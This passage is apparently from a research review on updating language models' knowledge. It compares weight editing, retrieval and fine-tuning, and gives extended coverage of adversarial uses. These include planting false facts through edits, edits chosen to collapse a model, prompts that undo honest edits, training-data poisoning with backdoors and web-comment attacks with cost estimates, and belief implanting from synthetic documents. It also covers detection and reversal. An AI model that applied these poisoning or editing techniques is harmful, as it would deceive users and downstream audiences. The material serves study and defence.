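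This approach would suit updates about news that is still uncertain, such as conflicting early reports of who won an election. The developer could teach the model how likely each outcome is instead of making it sure of one. But Qiu and colleagues did not test post-cutoff facts, and someone must supply the probabilities for every edited question. A developer could perhaps include "I don't know" among the answers, but the stored change would apply only to questions that resemble the edited one. It could also alter answers to unrelated questions, since the models kept only 69% to 77% of their original answers to such questions after editing.

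## False and harmful updates chosen by an adversary

The methods described so far assume that whoever updates a model wants it to be right. An adversary may instead insert false facts, or choose the edits that do the most damage to the rest of the model. A user can also defeat an honest edit by wording a question so that the model gives the old answer. A single planted falsehood is harder to notice than a collapse, because the model still seems normal instead of writing nonsense.

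### False facts inserted on purpose

Editing methods do not check whether the new fact is true. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing methods insert misinformation into open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The first three columns of results show how often each model gave the false answer. The last column shows the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same, as a range across the three models.

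| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.0% | 24.4% | 21.2% | – |
| ROME | 99.1% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 41% to 50% |
| MEMIT | 72.1% | 89.6% | 99.3% | 37% to 44% |
| IKE (in the prompt) | 60.3% | 77.8% | 87.0% | 55% to 66% |
| WISE (in a separate memory) | 100% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% |

The unedited models already matched the false answers more than a fifth of the time, so the edits account for only part of each score. Most of these methods still insert false facts reliably.

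Making a model reason from a falsehood is harder than making it repeat one. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B recalled every false fact but gave the answer that followed from them on only 21.0% of multi-step questions, up from 15.6% before editing. With WISE, the figure was 47.9%. Edited models seldom apply what they have learned, which limits attackers as well as honest developers.

When the edits described real changes in the world, the ROME-edited Llama 3 answered 45.6% of the multi-step questions as intended, a higher share than when the edits were arbitrary. The questions about real changes may simply have been easier, since 76% of them needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the others. But if these edits worked better because they were plausible, a false election result would be easier to plant than a claim that contradicts a settled fact.

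Mao and colleagues also argue that malicious edits are hard to notice. After ROME inserted misinformation into Llama 3 8B, the model's score fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on a test of yes-or-no questions and from 33.0% to 31.9% on a test of general knowledge. These averages cover only five edits. The mathematics scores also barely changed, but they are hard to trust because the old Llama 2 7B scored 92.3%, above the 88.2% that Kwon and colleagues measured for the much newer Qwen3 8B. However, the locality results in the table show that ROME changed more than half of Llama 3's answers to unrelated questions. Someone who ran only general benchmarks could miss the damage, but someone who also compared individual answers with those of the original model would probably notice it.

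The benchmark put its false facts in the prompts of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 without changing their weights, and the models adopted 87% to 95% of them. The results show that larger models also follow false text in their prompts, which is a danger for any system that searches the web. They do not show that an outsider can edit a commercial model.

### Why shared models are a risk

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that editing is a serious safety risk, largely because of the way people share open models. Anyone can download a model from a platform such as Hugging Face, change it and upload the result. The platform does not verify that the new version came from the training its publisher describes. In their example, someone offers a model as an improved news summarizer. The model may summarize better but also contain a few planted falsehoods.

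Knowledge editing suits an adversary who wants to insert false or harmful claims into a model because the software is free, most methods need only one example per fact, and the edits take little time. MEMIT took almost 170 seconds to edit ten facts into a model with 7 billion weights. A user who noticed a false answer would probably assume it was an ordinary chatbot mistake.

The position paper argues that malicious edits are a risk even though most people use commercial systems, whose developers control the weights. Journalists and organizations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, it notes, and their readers may never learn that a model was involved. A developer's own employee could also edit a commercial model. The paper acknowledges that unedited models already produce misinformation, but argues that a few targeted falsehoods may escape many existing checks,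 which look for systematic patterns.

The argument that attackers have the opportunity to make harmful edits is convincing, but the malicious uses reviewed come from research papers, not from known attacks. Of the proposed remedies, independent verification of how a publisher made a model would help if it were practical, but a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits would do little against an attacker, who would not declare any.

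### Edits chosen for the damage they do

Occasionally, a single edit ruins a model, even when the new fact is true. GPT-J could no longer write coherent text after Yang, Sun and colleagues used ROME to teach it that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter (*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, 2024).

To find out how often this happens, they applied each edit in the CounterFact dataset to a fresh copy of the model. Running a full set of tests after every edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted a score above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. CounterFact contains almost 22,000 edits, so fewer than one in 250 collapsed any given model. The table shows the worst case for each model. PIQA is a commonsense test on which guessing scores 50%, and LAMBADA asks the model to complete a passage.

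| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 44.6% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 61.4% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

Averages over thousands of edits hide such rare failures, and the usual locality score can also miss them. An edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 6,275 but had a perfect locality score. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero for locality but left perplexity unchanged.

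An adversary would choose edits deliberately. Yang and colleagues collected the 107 different edits that had caused a collapse and applied them one after another, though they did not study an attacker. Nearly every combination of model and editing method collapsed within 60 edits. In Llama 2 7B, 107 ordinary ROME edits did barely any harm, leaving perplexity at 37.5, but the same number of harmful edits raised it to more than 100 billion. MEMIT did not cause a collapse in GPT-2 XL, but only because it inserted just 23 of the 107 facts.

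The position paper reports that later work has largely fixed the collapse from a single edit. According to the paper, the same research group avoided these cases by adapting ROME's original code, and another group's version, r-ROME, is less prone to collapse. Both fixes concern ROME, and neither guarantees that a long series of edits is safe. Anand found that some published settings still ruin models during ordinary sequential editing.

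A developer who accepts corrections from outside should therefore measure perplexity after each edit or small batch of edits. This takes little compute and would reveal a collapse before the model reached users, but it would not detect a planted falsehood, because that leaves perplexity almost unchanged.

### Honest edits and hostile questions

A correct edit can fail when a prompt mentions the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this "superficial editing". In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as the US president does so when asked directly, but reverts to Joe Biden if the prompt starts with a question about whether Biden is the president.

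They put three kinds of text before the test question: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that states the old fact. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer after CounterFact edits. In ordinary tests, the same edits succeeded at least 96% of the time, except for one result of 94.9% with PMET, a method related to MEMIT.

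| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question with the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These failure rates are higher for every method than they would be on ordinary edits, because Xie and colleagues kept only questions on which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to its old answer. This selection should hurt those three methods most, so if anything it favors AlphaEdit. Even so, the results do not prove that AlphaEdit is the weakest method, because the ranking changed with the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit reverted slightly less often than ROME after a Wikipedia summary. The experiment by Gu, Huang and colleagues, in which a passage supporting the old answer undid most AlphaEdit edits, is probably a better guide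 to the size of the problem.

This probably happens because editing adds a new answer without removing the old one. Xie and colleagues ran each question with and without the added text, then copied the model's internal state from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In the early layers, the added text slowed the build-up of the new answer at the subject's name. In the later layers, certain attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information separately, brought the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change only feed-forward layers, so they don't alter what those heads store. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that edits work through shortcuts.

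A search that finds an outdated article can have the same effect as a hostile user. A developer can test for this by showing the model a passage that mentions the outdated answer before asking about each taught fact.

### Poisoned training documents

An adversary without access to a model's weights can try to plant text in its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind so far. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 40 times as much clean text as the smallest.

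Those documents taught a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, rather than a false fact. An unusual trigger may appear nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents, but a false claim about a well-known fact competes with many true statements. A false claim about a recent event would face less competition, so it might take fewer documents to teach, but the experiment did not test this.

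Research suggests that making a model accept a false fact takes more documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 500 to 40,000 synthetic documents that presented a false claim as true. The claim typically took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and outlandish claims needed more. These figures don't show how deeply the models believed the claims. They are also not directly comparable with the 250, because the researchers chose the training data, whereas an attacker's documents would be scattered among billions of other tokens.

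#### How much planted text reaches a model

Developers filter their training data, and much planted text never gets through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on web pages. They worked on saved copies of pages from Common Crawl instead of posting on real sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

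P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, which automated posting could do. The estimate relies on one open filtering process, and real sites may block automated comments. Poisoning through advertisements failed because their text does not appear in the crawled pages.

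The researchers then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favored one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The results for the largest model are below.

| Share of training tokens poisoned | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
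|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Post-training on clean examples removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. Post-training may or may not weaken a specific false fact as much as it weakened the preference between companies.

Even the smallest dose was much larger than 250 documents. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. An attacker who succeeded on one page in 750 would have to try more than 7 million pages to place that many. These experiments therefore suggest that changing a model's beliefs is harder than the backdoor result makes it look.

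Rewriting source documents is one of the best ways to teach a model new facts, but it does not remove the danger of poisoned text. When Graf and colleagues passed poisoned text through a rewriting step, about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived, while cruder attacks based on nonsense or repeated instructions did not. A method such as EntiGraph could turn one false article into hundreds that repeat the same claim. Developers who rewrite news should check the source first.

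### Access, effort and visibility

Editing gives an attacker precise control over one copy of a model, while poisoning could reach many models but give the attacker little control over any of them.

| | Editing the weights | Poisoning the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the weights, and people willing to use the altered version | The ability to publish text online |
| Effort | Often one example per fact and a few minutes of computing | Many pages, most of which filters will discard |
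| Control | The attacker chooses the answer and can test it | The attacker cannot know which models will train on the text |
| People affected | Users of the altered copy and their audiences | Potentially users of every model trained on the same crawl |
| Visibility | General test scores may hardly change, but the weights differ from the original | The text is public, but hard to find among billions of documents |
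| Repair | Go back to the original weights | Remove the text and possibly retrain from scratch |

Poisoning is the greater concern for commercial systems because outsiders cannot access their weights. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing snapshots of a page to see what someone has added. They did not test how well these defences work.

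### Detecting and reversing an edit

The simplest way to check a shared model for tampering is to compare its weights with the original publisher's. This fails if the original is unavailable, or if the new publisher has also fine-tuned the model, because then most of the weights may differ for legitimate reasons.

Other detectors use a model's outputs and internal states while it answers. Mao and colleagues trained a classifier that recognized ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy, but such classifiers work poorly on editing methods they were not trained on. They also need a list of suspect facts to check, and a defender seldom knows which facts an attacker chose.

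*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) needs no list because its method works from the weights. To identify the inserted answer, the defender first makes several hundred edits to the same kind of model. The defender then trains unedited weights in one layer so that, given a fixed, meaningless input, the model outputs whatever answer the edited matrix contains. The defender can then use the trained weights to decode the matrix from a suspect model.

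To reverse an edit, the same researchers split the edited matrix into a sum of simpler ones, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of a term, and the vectors u and v give the term's directions. A ROME edit adds one matrix of this form, often a strong one, so removing the first k terms may remove the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the first term nearly matched the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 (1 means identical). In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several terms.

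The table shows results for single ROME edits. "New relations" means kinds of fact that were not in the decoder's training data.

| Model | Inserted answer identified | Identified for new relations | Original answer restored | Inserted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
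| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Identification works well, and was nearly as accurate with r-ROME. But the decoder recovers only the answer, such as "Toronto", and the defender still has to work out what the model now places in Toronto. Reversal is weaker on the newer models. The table also uses the best value of k for each model, which the researchers could find only because they knew the original answers, whereas a defender would have to guess it. Reversed versions of Llama 3 did as well as edited ones on six general tests, though the comparison did not include the unedited model.

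Removing the strongest terms can erase good edits along with bad ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports a way to reverse chosen edits and keep the rest. The method relies on different edits occupying different parts of the strongest terms, which seems to hold for a moderate number of edits but may not hold for thousands.

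### Whether fine-tuning removes edits

People who download a model often fine-tune it, which could remove a malicious edit or a useful one. In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then fine-tuned them on commonsense questions. The table shows the success rate of 10,000 edits from the ZsRE dataset before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After training all weights |
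|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but no setting removed them all, and the most effective kind of fine-tuning depended on the model. Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable defence against malicious edits, and it can also weaken legitimate ones.

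Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning only the edited layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all layers, but their evidence is doubtful. In their comparison, 90.6% of the 1,000 edits made to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit survived fine-tuning of all layers, and 57.8% survived fine-tuning of only the edited layers. However, their main results report 56.9% survival for what appears to be the same all-layer setting. If that figure is correct, fine-tuning only the edited layers would remove no more edits.

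Edited facts are more easily lost in fine-tuning than facts from pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared the two in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. Editing GPT-2 XL reduced its recall of pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, and several kinds of fine-tuning then barely changed it. Most fine-tuning methods reduced recall of edited facts much more. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. That would help a developer who wants to keep an update, but a malicious edit in an early layer could also survive if the next user trains only the later ones.

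Fine-tuning an edited model can remove a false answer without restoring the true one. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model originally answered that Laurent Cars had worked in Paris. An edit changed the answer to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London. Anyone who fine-tunes a suspect model to remove planted answers should therefore check that the new answers are correct, not only that the planted ones are gone.

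## Training and editing compared on the same facts

Researchers usually test each kind of update on its own facts, with its own models and question formats, which makes the scores hard to compare. A few experiments have tested two kinds of update, or an update and retrieval, on the same facts. Weight editing did badly in every experiment that included it, while the ranking of training and retrieval varied. Only one of these experiments measured how often updated models declined to answer questions about events that the update had left out.

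### Simulated events from 2030 to 2035

That experiment uses ParallelEvents (September 2026), a set of simulated events built by Zheng and colleagues that includes a football World Cup, a British election and a series of natural disasters. A language model drafted the events based on real ones. People then checked them for consistency, so that no two disasters struck the same place at the same time and every tournament bracket worked. Unlike counterfactual edits, the events rarely contradict what a model has already learned.

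In the main experiment, the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B answered 1,314 questions after 542 facts were inserted into them. About two fifths asked for a single fact, such as a typhoon's wind speed. The rest were split evenly between questions that link several facts and questions about an event's effects, for example on the economy.

Zheng and colleagues also propose an update method called SYNAPSE. GPT-4.1 writes news articles about the new events, and the model trains on them by predicting the next token, as in continued pretraining. The model then trains on pairs of responses with DPO. When a question concerns a taught fact, the preferred response contains reasoning that leads to the right answer, while the rejected one gives an outdated or invented answer or abstains needlessly. In 40% of the pairs, the question concerns an unknown event or a detail that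 no article mentions, and the model learns to prefer abstaining to inventing an answer. A last round of DPO uses general preference data from Tülu 3, an open collection of post-training data, to limit forgetting.

For each pair, the training minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))]) − λ × log P(preferred)

P₀ is the probability the model gave a response before this stage, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both β and λ are 0.1. At the start, the first term is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If the model becomes ten times as likely to give the preferred response and a tenth as likely to give the rejected one, that term falls to 0.49. Ordinary fine-tuning has only the last term, which doesn't directly lower the probability of a particular invented answer.

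The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. For IKE, the prompt contained the 32 most relevant facts.

| Method | All questions | Single fact | Several facts | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 6.9% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 12.6% |
| ROME | 7.6% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| MEMIT | 9.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| IKE | 64.2% | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| SYNAPSE | 73.7% | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% |
| SYNAPSE with 10 facts in the prompt | 79.8% | 98.5% | 54.8% | 76.9% |

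AlphaEdit did even worse than the other editors, scoring about 1% on each kind of question. The edited models often wrote incoherent text. Zheng and colleagues blame the many new names in ParallelEvents. They used editing settings from earlier research without tuning them for these events, so part of the failure may be the kind of collapse that Anand saw with published settings.

SYNAPSE's lead over IKE comes almost entirely from the questions about effects. Models using in-context methods abstained on 44% of those, even though the relevant facts were in the prompt. A sensible guess can also earn credit on these questions, because an answer needs only one relevant cause and the right trend. Models gave exact facts, especially numbers, more reliably when the facts were in the prompt than when they were stored in the weights.

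Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter or a single layer on the generated questions and answers averaged 12.0%. Instruction tuning on the preferred answers reached 65.2% in a smaller test with 150 facts, so the low average may have come from training too few weights. Retrieval methods that search a graph of facts averaged 17.1%, because the models abstained 72.5% of the time.

### Abstention on events left out of the update

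Zheng and colleagues also wrote 258 questions that no model could answer, so the right response is always to abstain. Some concern other events in the early 2030s or later, and some ask for details missing from all the training text, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The table shows how often each model abstained before and after the update with 542 facts.

| Model | Before the update | Event data only | Event data and general preference data |
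|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

Training on the event data made Llama and OLMo less likely to abstain, by 12 and 14 percentage points, even though two fifths of the preference pairs in that data rewarded abstention. Adding general preference data reversed the drop for Llama but only about a fifth of it for OLMo. After the full update, OLMo answered 88 of the unanswerable questions, up from 59. Gemma, which had abstained least at the start, abstained more after either kind of training. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so Llama's final rate is not clearly different from its original one.

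A smaller experiment with 150 facts separates the parts of the method. All the rows below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Right answers about taught events | Abstentions on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.9% |
| Articles only | 70.5% | 1.4% |
| Articles and event pairs | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| General pairs, then event pairs | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| Event and general pairs, alternating at every step | 89.5% | 2.9% |
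| Event and general pairs, alternating every 100 steps | 77.9% | 82.9% |

Training on articles alone almost eliminated abstention. The percentages are consistent with a test of 70 questions, which would mean the model abstained once. This is the most direct evidence so far that training on documents can make a model guess more as well as forget. But the researchers trained a finished assistant on 90 articles, ten times over, and did not repeat its post-training. A developer who updates the pretrained model and then runs the full post-training might see a much smaller drop in abstention.

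The version that alternated between event pairs and general pairs at every step gave the most correct answers about taught events, so anyone choosing by accuracy on new facts would have picked it, but it almost never abstained on the unanswerable questions. Zheng and colleagues suspect that alternating at every step diluted the examples of abstention. Their chosen method trains on event pairs first and general pairs afterward. It scored 85.6% on taught events, but the paper reports its abstention rate as 82.9% in one place and 70.0% in another.

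When the researchers raised the share of abstention examples among the event pairs from 10% to 50%, the abstention rate rose by nearly 53%, while accuracy fell by only 6.2%.

The edited models abstained on only 4.9% of the unanswerable questions after 542 edits. Much of their output was incoherent, so the other 95% cannot all count as fabrications. A user can tell that a garbled answer is useless, but not that a casualty figure is invented.

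Even for SYNAPSE, these rates probably overstate how well the method works. The test questions closely resemble those the model learned to abstain on, and the future dates may also encourage abstention. The test also does not record how confident the models were when they answered.

#### Effects on older facts

To test for forgetting, Zheng and colleagues measured the loss on 151 older facts that the original model had known well. The model gave the right answer a lower probability for 69% of these facts after SYNAPSE and for 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. The average probability per token fell by about 37% with SYNAPSE and 56% with fine-tuning. Some decline was likely because the facts were ones on which the original model did especially well, but that applies equally to both methods.

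The researchers also used SYNAPSE to insert 100 counterfactual edits into Llama 3.1 8B. When every training pair ranked a new answer above a familiar one, accuracy was 10.0% on related questions whose answers should not have changed. Accuracy rose to 52.1% when they added pairs that ranked the true answer higher for unedited facts. The model seems to have learned from the one-sided data to reject familiar answers in general, which is a good reason to include unchanged facts in any set of corrections.

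### Half a million changes to Wikidata

ParallelEvents inserts at most 1,536 facts at once, far fewer than change in the real world. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 506,035 questions and answers from real changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They gave the changes in eight batches to five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, includes rewordings, questions in the voice of characters such as a pirate or a detective, questions that combine two changes, and similar facts that should stay the same.

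ROME, its variant r-ROME and MEMIT ruined Llama 2 7B within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores its changes in a separate memory, lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits, about 2% of the full set, the model's accuracy had fallen back to its level before editing.

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning did better than any of the editors. It worked well for roughly the first 100,000 changes and then declined, eventually falling below the original model on unchanged facts and on questions that combine two changes. Thede and colleagues largely prevented this by merging adapters. After each batch, they averaged the new adapter with the earlier one:

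merged adapter = (1 − w) × earlier adapter + w × new adapter

With a merging weight w of 0.25, the model learned less from each batch at first but forgot little. It overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 changes, and training on later batches sometimes improved its answers about earlier ones.

Retrieval was the most accurate method. The system stored all the questions and answers and gave the model the two closest matches, which at most doubled the time per answer. It was almost perfect on the original questions because the stored text included them. Accuracy was 78.6% on rewordings and 66.2% on questions in a character's voice. On questions that combined two changes, it was barely better than no update, because the search found both necessary facts only 10% of the time.

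WikiBigEdit is the best evidence on scale, but many of its changes don't reflect recent events. One question is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. Wikidata editors routinely add old facts, and a model may have learned some of them in pretraining. The benchmark measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether a model that had forgotten a fact abstained or made up an answer.

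### Real events from 2024 and 2025

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) used a much smaller set of facts but gave each one a date. They collected 513 changes that happened between January 2024 and October 2025 in fields such as politics, sport and company leadership. All the results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023. "One date" questions need a single new fact. A "several dates" question might ask for everyone who was the world's richest person during 2024.

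| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.9% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| ROME | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| WISE | 46.8% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 16.9% |
| Chronos | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% |

None of the three editors improved on the original model's answers about new events. One reason is that an edit replaces one answer with another and has no way to record when each was true. For example, the dataset lists the world's richest person on five dates in the first half of 2024, when the title passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault and Jeff Bezos. The model edited with WISE answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates and was right about two.

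LoRA fine-tuning taught the model most of the individual facts, but the model could rarely combine them. The scoring exaggerates this weakness, because answers had to match the reference exactly, so a list missing one name scored zero. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of popular misconceptions, from 45.5% to 40.3%.

With retrieval, accuracy on events before 2024 fell from 45.9% to 10.8% because the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts, all of which dated from 2024 or later. The model had not forgotten the earlier events, since its weights had not changed. Chronos, a retrieval system by Liu, Cao and Li, avoids this drop by prompting the model to recall earlier events and placing them on a timeline with the retrieved facts. Without this step, GPT-4o's accuracy on the older events fell from 64.0% to 6.3%.

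Chronos also takes dates into account when it ranks facts:

score = 0.75 × similarity in meaning + 0.25 × e^(−d/180)

Here d is the number of days between the fact and the period in the question. A fact within the period loses nothing, while one 180 days away loses about 0.16. This helps because similarity in meaning hardly distinguishes the richest person in January from the richest person in June.

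The prompts asked for a word or phrase and gave no option to abstain, so outdated answers, invented answers and guesses that narrowly missed all count the same.

#### Continued pretraining and fine-tuning on the same events

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, January 2026) compared retrieval with two kinds of training. It used Wikipedia's descriptions of 2024 events in the United States and more than 10,000 questions, each meant to require several facts. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

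| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning on questions | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The gap between the two kinds of training is hard to interpret. Both used adapters on the attention layers only, and Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learns almost no new facts that way. This could explain why continued pretraining gained only 4 to 7 points, but it makes the success of fine-tuning more puzzling.

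A likely explanation is that the fine-tuned models learned how to take the test. They chose answers through an added classification layer. One language model wrote their training questions and another wrote the test questions, both about the same events. Right options written by a language model often differ from wrong ones in length or style, and a classifier can learn to detect the difference. Fine-tuning raised accuracy just as sharply on QASC, an older set of science questions that did not depend on recent news, from 34–46% to 78–87%. Questions about 2024 events left out of the training would have separated knowledge of the events from skill at the format, but Yang, Song and colleagues did not include any.

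These results and those for ParallelEvents therefore don't settle whether training beats retrieval. Retrieval was better at recalling single facts in every experiment that used open questions and retrieved the right text. Training did better mainly where a model had to reason about an event's consequences.

### How firmly a false fact takes hold

A developer wants a model to keep a taught fact when a user argues against it, but only if the fact is true. *Believe It or Not* compares three ways of inserting false claims: prompting, AlphaEdit and training on synthetic documents. The researchers inserted 24 claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models used in most of this research. The claims ranged from plausible news from after the cutoff to the assertion that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

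For each claim, the researchers tried 20 persuasive prompts and kept the best. For AlphaEdit, they broke a long description of the claim into single-sentence edits. For the third method, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model brought up the claim in unrelated conversations.

In ordinary use, the prompt and the documents both worked well. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models that had absorbed this claim used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected their estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. AlphaEdit often inserted one detail of a claim without the rest.

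The methods differed most when someone challenged the claim. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Models trained on documents usually maintained it, except when it was among the most absurd, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Giving Qwen3 32B, a smaller reasoning model, more time to think made almost no difference. The models were not always consistent. The one trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to find the error in a text.

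AlphaEdit's poor results under challenge seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that facts inserted with ROME and MEMIT survived repeated contradiction. But Huang and colleagues tested short single facts, while the claims here came with pages of supporting detail, and errors are easier to expose when a model has learned only part of a story.

The researchers also trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents for 20 false and 20 true claims. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe recognized most of the false claims, but it failed on every claim about events after the cutoff and on three of the five about earlier news. Nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts a false report of a recent event, so the model can end up representing it the same way as a true one.

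#### Losing track of what is real

In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger repeated part of this comparison with Qwen3 8B in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained 25 copies, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. When a user said twice that the claim was wrong, these copies maintained it more often than models given the claim only in the prompt.

They also checked whether the training had affected the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. They asked whether each of 48 names was real or fictional and calculated

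separation = average P("real") for 24 real names − average P("real") for 24 fictional names

A perfect score is 1, and 0 means the model can't tell invented names from real ones. The models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of this ability, while their scores on three general tests hardly changed. A model that mistakes more invented names for real ones may also be more likely to give details about an event that never happened, though Sutradhar and Roger did not test this.

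The damage was much smaller in a model trained on documents about many different false claims, with the relevant claim stated before each document. This taught the model to accept whatever claim appeared in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, it was asked simple questions about new ones and accepted them without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. The researchers intend the method for safety testing, but in a deployed system it would make false text in that part of the prompt far more dangerous.

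#### The same strength for true and false facts

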